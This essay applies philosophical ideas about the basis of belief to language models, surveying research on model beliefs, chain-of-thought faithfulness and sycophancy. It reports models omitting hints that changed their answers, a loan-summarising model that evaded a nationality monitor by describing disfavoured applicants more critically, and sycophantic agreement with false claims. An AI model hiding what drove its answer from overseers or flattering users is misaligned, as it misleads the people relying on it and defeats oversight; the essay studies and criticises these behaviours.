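An improper basis and an unreliable one are different faults. Dora's basis is proper but unreliable in her circumstances, while Ben's basis under the truth-giving demon is improper but perfectly reliable. In ordinary life the two faults usually occur together, because people who guess or follow their prejudices tend to be wrong more often than people who look. Theories that disagree about what is wrong with guessing therefore agree about almost every guess that anyone actually makes. They disagree most about cases where only one of the faults is present.

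Our reactions to the truth-giving demon deserve some caution for the same reason. If we deny that Ben knows his platform, we may be treating his guess like the unreliable guesses we are used to, as Goldman suspected we do with wishful thinking. A reliabilist could add that nobody earns their eyesight either, and that a demon who always gives Ben the right answer is in effect an extra sense.

But an ordinary passenger's eyesight gives her evidence that she can weigh against other evidence. If the loudspeaker announced a change of platform, she would reconsider. Ben would go on believing whatever the demon planted, even if all his evidence pointed the other way. Anyone who thinks that knowledge involves responding to reasons can therefore deny that Ben knows, even though his belief follows the facts. Tana goes further, using a dilemma from Michael Williams to argue that separating knowledge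 entirely from good reasons would change the ordinary concept so much that the sceptic would have been largely right about it. This overstates the case, since the reliabilist can point out that chick-sexers and small children ordinarily know things without being able to give reasons. Still, neither example involves someone who has a good reason in view and fails to use it.

The two faults also have different remedies. If Ben learnt that the chance demon had made him guess, he would have to give up his belief until he had looked at the board again. If he learnt that the truth-giving demon had planted it, he would lose the reason he thought he had, but her perfect record would give him a new one, so he could keep the belief and hold it on a proper basis for the first time. Even if he never learnt about the demon, a fellow passenger who had checked his answers every morning for a year would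 have good reason to follow him to platform four. But those checks would not show that Ben had read the board, because the demon would have produced the same answers.

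## Can a language model's answer have a basis, and can the model report it?

A passenger who has checked Ben's answers for a year can rely on them without knowing what produces them. People who use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are often in a similar position. The philosophers who write about Schaffer's demon discuss human believers, so we can apply the idea to language models only by inference from two separate bodies of work. That inference depends on what, if anything, could count as the basis of a model's answer.

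*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model works. The model receives the text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers, which transform the information in them and move it from earlier tokens to later ones. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a probability, which should be high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana". The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The calculations depend on numbers called *parameters*, which developers set by training. In *pre-training*, they give the model the beginning of a passage, compare its prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the parameters slightly to make that token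 more probable. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text. In *fine-tuning*, they typically ask people to rate several answers to the same question, then adjust the parameters so that the model produces more answers like the ones people rated highly.

### Do language models have beliefs?

A demon can debase a model's beliefs only if the model has some. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin et al., 2024) argues that whether a model has beliefs depends on what its internal states are *for*. A false belief is defective, but there need be nothing wrong with imagining something false, such as that one is head chef at a French restaurant. After pre-training alone, a model's internal states may represent the world, but their job is to help predict text, and a false but simpler picture of the world would do that job well if it predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues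 conclude that such models generally have no beliefs. But if raters reward truthful answers during fine-tuning, truth can become part of what the internal states are for, and those states may then be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the objection that raters can only reward what they themselves believe to be true.

Herrmann and Levinstein give less weight to the goal of training, because a model may track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution favours organisms that leave descendants, yet it has produced people who get many things right. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a marker that separates true claims from false ones. They propose four standards, which a marker can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

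- *Accuracy*: the marker is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it gives consistent results for related claims, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it in producing its answers.

Accuracy alone is not enough. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained *probes*, small separate programs that read a model's internal states, to tell whether a sentence was true. The probes did well on test sentences without negations, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently detected something that merely correlated with truth in the original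 sentences. There is also some evidence against uniformity, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that models seemed to represent truth differently even in closely related kinds of sentence.

The two accounts disagree most clearly about a pair of models with identical parameters. Suppose one model's developers chose its training text because it was true, while the other's text merely happened to be true. Hofweber and colleagues think this difference matters, so their account seems to imply that one model could have beliefs while the other had none, although both perform the same calculations on every question. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, either both have beliefs or neither does. Their standards are more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, because the developers' reasons for choosing the text make no difference to what either model will do.

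*Deflationists* deny that models have any mental states. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply to two of the deflationists' main arguments. One is based on the mistakes models make. A student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's has probably not understood arithmetic, and models sometimes fail in a similar way when someone slightly changes a familiar problem. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have causes other than a lack of understanding. For example, models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens and have no direct access to its letters.

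The other deflationist argument is that a model is only predicting the next token, or only multiplying tables of numbers. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people's behaviour also has a neurological explanation, and that most of us do not think this rules out a psychological one. Predicting how to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" may also require logic. They defend attributing beliefs to models in an undemanding sense that does not require consciousness. In this sense, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays a belief's usual role in producing behaviour. Their replies show that these deflationist arguments are inconclusive, but showing that a particular model believes a particular thing takes further evidence.

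Such evidence is hard to get. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. They find that what models appear to believe depends far more on context than the beliefs of people or animals do, and that a model may respond to a description of a situation by role-playing. We can judge what a man believes by his actions, as when he insists that the ice is safe but will not step onto it. We cannot check a chatbot's beliefs this way if it only produces text.

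If the deflationists are right, models know nothing and, strictly speaking, cannot be victims of Schaffer's demon. But people can still learn from them. Hofweber and colleagues note that someone can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though the snow knows nothing. Whether she gains knowledge depends on what made the tracks. If a prankster made them with a carved hoof on a night when a deer happened to pass by, and she concludes that a deer was there, she is right only by luck. We can likewise ask what process produced a model's answer, and whether that process is a good way to answer such questions, without deciding whether the answer expresses a belief. In this thinner sense, an answer can have a good or bad basis even if the model has no beliefs.

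### The computation, the training and the stated reasons

Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Someone who asks for the basis of this answer could be asking which computation produced it, what in the model's training explains that computation, or what reasons the model would give. These questions can have quite different answers.

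In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated the computation by building an approximate copy of the model out of *features*, components that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as "Texas" or "capital". They then traced how the features influenced one another on the way to the answer. This suggested that the model first went from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to Austin. To test this in the original model, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step reasoning. The answer may therefore have had more than one basis, just as a person can hold a belief for both a good reason and a bad one.

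The training history explains how the model came to compute this way, much as a forgotten lesson explains someone's belief that tigers are native to Asia. A bad history can produce a good mechanism. Suppose a company rewards a model for producing whatever totals its bookkeepers expect. This is a bad incentive because it rewards agreement rather than correct arithmetic. But if the bookkeepers are nearly always right and don't reveal their totals, the most reliable way to agree with them is to add up the figures, and the model may learn to do that.

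A model can also learn a bad mechanism from good training data. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the old riddle in which a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon refuses to operate because "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models reliably give it. But they have also given it in versions where the parent who died was the mother. Even if every text from which a model learnt the riddle answered it correctly, the model may have learnt only to give that answer to any story of roughly this shape. Its answer to the original riddle would then be right but have a bad basis. Grzankowski and colleagues add that people make similar mistakes. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that the question should say Noah. They conclude that such errors don't show that a model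 cannot reason at all.

Evidence of a bad incentive in training is therefore a reason to investigate a model's answers, but it does not show that those answers have a bad basis. It may still be the best evidence available to someone who cannot examine the model's computation.

A model's stated reasons can also differ from the computation that produced its answer. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learnt to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. As in the police chief experiment, the model gave a respectable reason in place of the one that made the difference. Smith and colleagues caution that this behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model was planning to conceal something or had merely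 acquired a reflex.

### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. The model then uses this text to produce the answer, so a chain of thought can be part of the computation as well as an account of it. Its *faithfulness* is the degree to which the reasons given in it match what produced the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding misleading cues to their prompts. Young (2026) explains in *Lie to Me* that some prompts contained worked examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern, while others attributed an answer to an authority. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers on difficult reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought did not mention the cues.

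In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two *reasoning models*, which developers have trained to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from academic tests and, when a hint changed the answer, checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a detailed explanation could still omit what had changed the answer. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

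Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are publicly available, using 498 questions and nearly 42,000 runs. The models acknowledged the hints at overall rates ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and a model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. These figures depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rates varied much more than that between models, so low faithfulness does not seem to be a fixed feature of reasoning models.

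When a hint changes a correct answer, the new answer is wrong, so some of these cases, like the stocking study, lack the *true* belief that debasement involves. Young also describes a more relevant study by Cornish and Rogers. On 445 logical puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. If the helpful hints led it to correct answers, its reasoning omitted their influence most often in the cases that resemble debasement. This result covers only one model and one kind of puzzle.

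An explanation can be incomplete without being false. A woman who says she took a job for its salary, without mentioning that the office is near her home, may have given one of her real reasons. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that tests with hints count such incompleteness as unfaithfulness. They first reproduced the usual result with three fairly small models. In each setting, when a model changed its answer to the hinted one, its chain of thought did not mention the hint at least 80 per cent of the time. They then replaced these chains of thought with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had helped produce it, even though it did not mention the hint.

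Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, the probability that at least one of sixteen responses would mention it was close to 90 per cent for one model but below 50 per cent for the other two. When the hint was a visual mark or hidden label, extra attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase for the professor's opinion as evidence that many of the original explanations were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the increase does not show that any particular explanation was merely incomplete. If one response in sixteen mentions the hint, the other fifteen may still be misleading, and a user usually reads only one.

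Their experiment with the dots is harder to dismiss. A hint may lead a model to write an argument for the hinted answer, and the argument may then lead it to give that answer. The argument would then be a real part of the computation. But if a different hint would have led the model to argue just as confidently for a different answer, the argument does not explain why the model favoured this one. Similarly, in the police chief experiment, education may have been a real reason even where the applicant's sex determined how much it counted.

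### A sound method and a false explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine its last digit, 5. Together these gave the correct answer, 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

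A plausible explanation is that the model learnt to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its parameters until its sums came out right, but it learnt to explain addition from texts in which people describe how they add. This would resemble Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own choices.

The model's answer is not debased, since combining the rough size of a sum with its last digit is a reasonable way to add. Like Ben, the model gives a false account of its basis, but its basis is good, unlike his. An unfaithful explanation therefore does not prove that an answer has a bad basis. A faithful explanation does not prove that the basis is good either, since a model that writes "I chose B because the hidden label says B" may be accurately reporting a worthless basis.

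The explanation of the sum also came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it. This roughly parallels Leite's view of sincerely declared reasons, because writing down a consideration can give it a causal role it did not have before. But the dots experiment shows that this does not always happen, since many answers stayed the same without the reasoning.

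Lindsey and colleagues found that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The examples therefore show that a model can compute an answer one way and describe a different method, but they don't show how often this happens.

### What a model can report about its own processing

Failing to report something is different from being unable to report it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how changes in its internal state affect the chance that it will produce that word, immediately or later. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts to find a general readiness to say the word rather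 than its role in a single sentence. This let them list the words the model was most disposed to produce, given its internal state at any point.

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". It wrote only the numbers, but "halfway" and "done" appeared among the words the method picked out as it counted. The researchers conclude that models have a small set of internal states they can report, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of processing that they cannot. When the researchers suppressed the reportable states, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

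They also found some connection between what a model would say about its conduct and what it does. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even in conversations that nobody interrupted. When they removed the internal states the training had introduced, most of the improvement disappeared. A model's reports and its unspoken reasoning can therefore draw on the same internal states, which counts against the view that everything a model says about itself is made up afterwards.

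However, these findings do not show that a model can report the *basis* of its answers. Suppose "Texas" is among the words a model is ready to say while it works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could then report that it has Texas in mind, but this is different from being able to report that Texas led it to "Austin". Wright drew the same distinction for people's trains of thought. To report the connection, a model would need another way to detect it or would have to guess, as it seems to have done with the sum.

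The method is also approximate, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. It has had some outside scrutiny. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they discussed the work with one of the Anthropic researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. They compare the findings with the theory that the brain makes a small part of its processing widely available for reasoning and report. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

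### The comparison with apparent inference in people

A chain of thought that could be removed without changing the answer seems to closely resemble Cunningham's merely apparent inferences, in which a person's reasoning leaves her beliefs just as they were. The model writes out an argument and then gives its answer, but something else seems to have determined that answer. In both cases the argument would look the same whether or not it had any effect, so studying its wording more carefully may not show whether it did.

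The dots experiment cannot prove that a particular chain of thought contributed nothing to the answer, though. A model may have two routes to the same answer, one through the written argument and one that it uses when the argument is missing. Similarly, a woman who believes that her train has left because two friends each told her so is relying on both of them, even though she would still believe it if one had said nothing.

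Some unfaithful explanations resemble ordinary reticence more than apparent inference. Young searched for keywords that acknowledged the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the models' intermediate reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hints' influence but suppress it in their answers. The answers may also omit it simply because final answers are usually short and leave out much of the working. In either case, the hint was hidden only from someone who read the answer without the reasoning. That makes the model more like an employer who knows he prefers a man but does not mention it than like Ben, who does not know he is guessing.

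The comparison is weakest on how things seem. A debased belief must seem well based to its holder, but none of these experiments shows that anything seems any way to a model. A model might represent its answer as well supported, which would count as seeming in a weak sense, but a persuasive chain of thought is not enough to show that it does. The experiments show that an answer can seem well based to the reader, who is a different believer with her own reasons.

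Investigators can also test models in ways they can't test people. Uhlmann and Cohen had to compare groups of participants, because nobody can judge the same applicant twice without remembering the first time. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model starts each new conversation in the same state. An investigator can therefore ask it the same question with and without a hint, and find out whether the hint changed that answer. Investigators can also alter the model's internal state, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced a model's representation of Texas with one of California.

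Researchers can already trace some of the causes of a model's answers, much as the imaginary neurologist traced the causes of Anna's beliefs. Someone who can examine the computation could in principle find the basis of an answer. In practice, researchers cannot yet explain many of the calculations, and most users have no access to them.

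## What is a model's agreement worth when it was trained to please?

Grace is 70 per cent sure that her off-peak ticket is valid on the 9.20 train. She tells a chatbot that she thinks it is and asks whether she is right. It correctly says yes. But it would probably have said yes even if the ticket had not been valid, because it tends to agree with whatever its users suggest. Its answer is true but *insensitive*, like the guess Ben would have made whichever platform his train was leaving from. Grace cannot tell from the wording that her opinion, not the ticket's conditions, produced the reply.

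*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to say what the user appears to believe or want, whether or not it is true. Researchers measure it in very different ways, and a review by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ones. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false claims, approval of a user's conduct in a quarrel, support for her political views, and failure to question how she frames a request for advice. A test that counts only errors will miss Grace's case, because the chatbot made none.

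### How approval comes to reward agreement

Developers cannot ask people to rate every answer a language model writes during training. Instead, they usually use a large set of human ratings to train a second model, called a *preference model*, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then train the language model using the preference model's scores in place of human ratings. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

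In its simplest form, the method uses approval as a substitute for truth. A rater who wrongly believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon may sincerely prefer an answer that confirms this to one that corrects it. When the rater is right, she approves of an answer that agrees with her whether the model worked it out or merely repeated her opinion, so her rating doesn't favour working it out. The bookkeepers who rewarded a model for matching their totals avoided this problem by not showing it the totals. Chatbot users, however, often reveal their opinions, which a model can repeat more easily than it can check.

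Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether the preference data that Anthropic used for training rewarded agreement with the user. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and calculated how well the features predicted which answer people preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors, although people were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. The reward for agreement was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points.

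Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This comparison exaggerates the problem, since a bare correction is a poor answer in other ways. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters who could not look anything up also chose the truthful answer less reliably on harder misconceptions.

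The same researchers found that some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against the preference model, but some sycophancy was already there when training began. When they instead used the preference model to pick the best of several answers, two forms became less common, so approval is only part of the explanation for sycophancy.

Dropping an answer because the user objects to it is one form of sycophancy, and the evidence about its origin is now clearer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of publicly available models at different stages of training. Models that had only gone through pre-training seldom did this, but every version with further training did. That further training includes imitating sample answers as well as learning from preferences, so this comparison alone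 does not show that human approval is the cause. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up answers they held firmly as often as answers they held loosely. Giving way to such an objection is therefore not a sign that these models were unsure, though it often is in a person.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training already combined several rewards, including some for correct and helpful answers, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged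 impulsive actions.

OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. On Sunday the 27th it changed the model's standing instructions because of what it had seen, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before the release had generally gone well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update largely because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But users' approval had helped to distort the model, so users were likely to approve of it whether or not it had become worse at telling people the truth.

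This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and no experiment isolated the cause. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The episode does show that users can like a sycophantic model enough for their approval to mislead its developers.

### How much a yes should move Grace

Suppose a sycophantic model agrees with 95 per cent of users whose claim is true and 80 per cent of users whose claim is false. Suppose also that 1,000 users are each 70 per cent sure of some claim, and 700 of them are right. The model agrees with 665 of the 700 who are right and 240 of the 300 who are wrong, so 665 of its 905 agreements, or about 73.5 per cent, are with users who are right. If Grace is one of these users and the model agrees with her, her confidence should rise from 70 per cent to about 73.5 per cent.

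Suppose a *discriminating* model also agrees with 95 per cent of users whose claim is true, but with only 10 per cent of those whose claim is false. It agrees with 665 users who are right, as before, but with only 30 who are wrong. Its agreement should raise Grace's confidence to about 95.7 per cent.

| | Sycophantic model | Discriminating model |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees if the claim is true | 95% | 95% |
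| Agrees if the claim is false | 80% | 10% |
| Grace's confidence after a yes | 73.5% | 95.7% |
| Grace's confidence after a no | 36.8% | 11.5% |

These results follow from Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the reply if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A yes from the sycophantic model has a ratio of 95 divided by 80, or about 1.2, while a yes from the discriminating model has a ratio of 95 divided by 10, or 9.5. Grace starts with odds of 7 to 3 that her ticket is valid, and multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives her new odds.

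Both models might send Grace the same words. They differ only in what they say to users who are wrong, so a tester who looked only at conversations with users who are right could not tell them apart. If Grace mistakes the sycophantic model for the discriminating one, she will be almost 96 per cent confident when the reply justifies less than 74 per cent confidence, even though her ticket is valid and the reply is true.

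A no from the sycophantic model is much more informative than a yes. The model is four times as likely to say no when the claim is false as when it is true, so a no should lower Grace's confidence to about 37 per cent. Such replies are rare, though, and if the model changes its answer as easily as those Yao and colleagues tested, one objection from Grace may turn the no into a yes.

Asking the same question repeatedly is also less useful than it might seem, because the answers are not independent when each is a response to the same opinion of Grace's. If ten yeses were independent, they would raise her confidence to about 93 per cent, even at a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 each.

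Even where a reply's wording contains some trace of sycophancy, that trace may be hard to use. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A program given only the text identified the kind correctly 57.8 per cent of the time, although the model's internal states separated all three perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. Someone trying to detect Grace's problem would need to separate sycophantic from honest agreement, and this result does not show that internal states do that.

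### Tests with false statements

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites studies from 2025 that measured how often models yield to users. Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 per cent of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent, so most of the sycophantic cases did not replace a right answer with a wrong one. In another study, models agreed 63.7 per cent of the time on average when a user simply stated a wrong opinion, with rates from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent across seven model families.

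Mathematics allows a stricter test because experts can establish that a statement is false. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) collected problems from that year's mathematics competitions, had a language model turn them into plausible but false theorems, and had an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist check and refine them. One problem was to find all functions that satisfy a certain equation, and the only solution is the function that is zero everywhere. The false version was to prove that a nonzero function also satisfies it. Models received 504 such statements, and a separate model judged whether they had noticed the fault or "proved" the falsehood. This judge agreed with human labels on 95 per cent of a sample of 250 responses.

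Of the ten models tested, GPT-5 did best but still produced proofs of false statements in 29.0 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 70.2 per cent. Telling models to check the statement first reduced these rates but did not eliminate the problem.

Some of these failures may be due to weak mathematics rather than sycophancy. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version 47.7 per cent of the time when it could not solve the original, but only 21.5 per cent when it could. The second figure is better evidence of sycophancy because the model could solve the true version in those cases. Models accepted false theorems even more often when Petrov and colleagues made it appear that the models had proposed the theorems themselves, and then asked for proofs. So part of what the test measures seems to be a readiness to do whatever task the model is given, rather than deference to a user's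 opinion. This makes little difference for Grace, because either tendency could produce a yes that does not depend on her ticket.

Models released since GPT-5 (August 2025) are better at mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one of them, GPT-5.5, scored 98 per cent on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad and 74 per cent on research-level questions. The paper also introduces a harder successor to the test of Petrov and colleagues, with 87 false statements based on research papers from February to April 2026. It concludes that language models still frequently claim to prove false statements, so getting better at solving problems has not made them reliable at recognising when a statement is false.

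However, tests that contain only false statements give just one of the two rates that Grace needs. A model that rejected every statement would get a perfect score, even though its rejections would be worthless. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, avoid this by using 200 true statements and 200 matching false ones. Before further training, their small eight-billion-parameter model labelled 38.0 per cent of the false statements false, but also 38.5 per cent of the true ones. It often ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Their figures imply that it labelled 21 per cent of the true statements true and 26.5 per cent of the false ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A mathematician who was 70 per cent sure of a theorem should have stayed at about 70 per cent after this model labelled it true.

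Cheng and colleagues then rewarded the model for correct verdicts on thousands of matched pairs. By the same calculation, it now called 48.5 per cent of the true statements true and 20.5 per cent of the false ones, so its approval would raise the mathematician's confidence to about 85 per cent. It also rejected more than half of the true statements. On a separate test containing only false statements, its score rose from 40.4 to 86.9 per cent, but Cheng and colleagues warn that much of this gain could come from saying "false" more often.

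These results are for a small model that its own developers evaluated, so we cannot infer from them how much a leading model's agreement is worth. The test also has the model judge a statement that no user has endorsed. Sharma and colleagues came closer to Grace's situation by having users suggest either a right or a wrong answer while admitting that they were unsure. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27 per cent. To estimate what agreement is worth, a tester needs to compare how often the model agrees with right and wrong suggestions, because a model that agrees with a right suggestion may have agreed with a wrong one too.

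### Users who take each reply as evidence

Grace asked one question, but many people discuss an idea with a chatbot at length. Batista and Griffiths model a user who revises her confidence by Bayes's theorem after every reply. She starts with some evidence, picks a hypothesis with a probability equal to her confidence in it, and tells the chatbot her choice. A sycophantic chatbot then gives her examples drawn from the world as it would be if her hypothesis were true, and she treats them as ordinary evidence because she doesn't know how they were chosen. With an impartial chatbot, the examples would come from the actual world, and she would gradually approach the truth.

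They prove that such users make no progress on average. A user who is 70 per cent sure of a claim expects to see examples that fit it 70 per cent of the time and examples that fit its denial 30 per cent of the time. Users voice the two hypotheses in those same proportions and receive examples to match, so on average the examples are what they already expected. But a user who keeps receiving examples that fit her own hypothesis becomes increasingly confident in it. Out of 100 users, 70 might become almost certain of the claim and 30 almost certain of its denial, which leaves the group's average confidence in the claim at 70 per cent. If the claim is true, those 70 have a true belief, but their conversations would have made them just as certain of it had it been false.

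Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people who played a game against GPT-5.1. The players saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds they stated a hypothesis, such as "increases by two", and received a new sequence. Of those who received random even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent of those whose chatbot had no special instructions. Confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by an average of 56.8 points in the random group but rose by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot. A chatbot instructed to confirm each player's hypothesis had about the same effects as the ordinary one.

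In this game a chatbot could mislead players without flattery or falsehood. When the chatbot was instructed to praise players but not told which sequences to choose, 11.8 per cent of players found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples seems to have held players back, even though every example could be genuine. The ordinary chatbot may have chosen sequences that fitted the hypothesis because it treated the task as illustrating it. The game was short and had little at stake, so it shows that the choice of examples can mislead people, but not how strongly it affects their serious beliefs.

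Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate longer conversations. Suppose the question is whether a vaccine is safe, and it is. The user starts at 50 per cent. In each of 100 rounds:

1. She states an opinion, choosing it with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth.
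3. An impartial reply truthfully reports one of them at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever would best support the opinion she has just stated, even if it is false.
4. She updates her confidence by Bayes's theorem, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues varied the proportion of sycophantic replies from none to all, ran 10,000 conversations at each level, and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent confident that the vaccine was dangerous. This almost never happened when the chatbot was impartial and the user assumed that it was. It happened significantly more often when just 10 per cent of replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were. When all replies were sycophantic, users became certain of whichever opinion they happened to state first. The other half of the users became certain that the vaccine was safe, and were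 right only because they had started with the true opinion.

A chatbot that could report only true evidence misled fewer users, but it still misled some by choosing which truths to mention. Preventing a model from stating falsehoods is therefore not enough to make its agreement trustworthy.

### Does it help to know about sycophancy?

In the same study, some users know that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how often. They treat every rate as equally likely at first and revise this estimate along with their opinion about the vaccine. Chandra and colleagues found that these users become certain of the falsehood much less often. But when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies are sycophantic, they still do so significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 per cent, the risk falls because constant agreement reveals that the chatbot is sycophantic. A chatbot restricted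 to true statements misleads these users more often than one that can invent evidence, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of bias.

The remaining risk is small because someone with correct assumptions and perfect reasoning who becomes 99 per cent sure of something will be wrong about one time in a hundred at most. This limit has little to do with sycophancy. Averaged over all the rates of sycophancy that the informed user considers possible, her chance of becoming that sure of the falsehood therefore cannot be much above 1 per cent. Chandra and colleagues reasonably point out that even a very small increase affects many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

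Knowing about sycophancy protects these users from false certainty, but it doesn't give them the information they wanted. When nearly every reply is sycophantic, the informed user learns to discount the replies and stays close to 50 per cent. If Grace knows that her chatbot agrees with 80 per cent of people who are wrong, her confidence stops at 73.5 per cent instead of reaching 95.7. This fits her evidence, but she has learnt almost nothing about her ticket.

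Real people may get less protection than the simulated users, who know exactly how sycophantic replies are produced and always allow for it. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe during conversations with a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy, but his delusion continued to grow. They also cite studies in which some people noticed a chatbot's sycophancy and accepted it as valid or even welcome.

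Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user's resistance to a sycophantic chatbot as an upper limit for people. That limit applies only to people who have no other source of information. The simulated user learns everything from the chatbot, whereas Grace can read the conditions printed on her ticket, which stay the same whatever she thinks.

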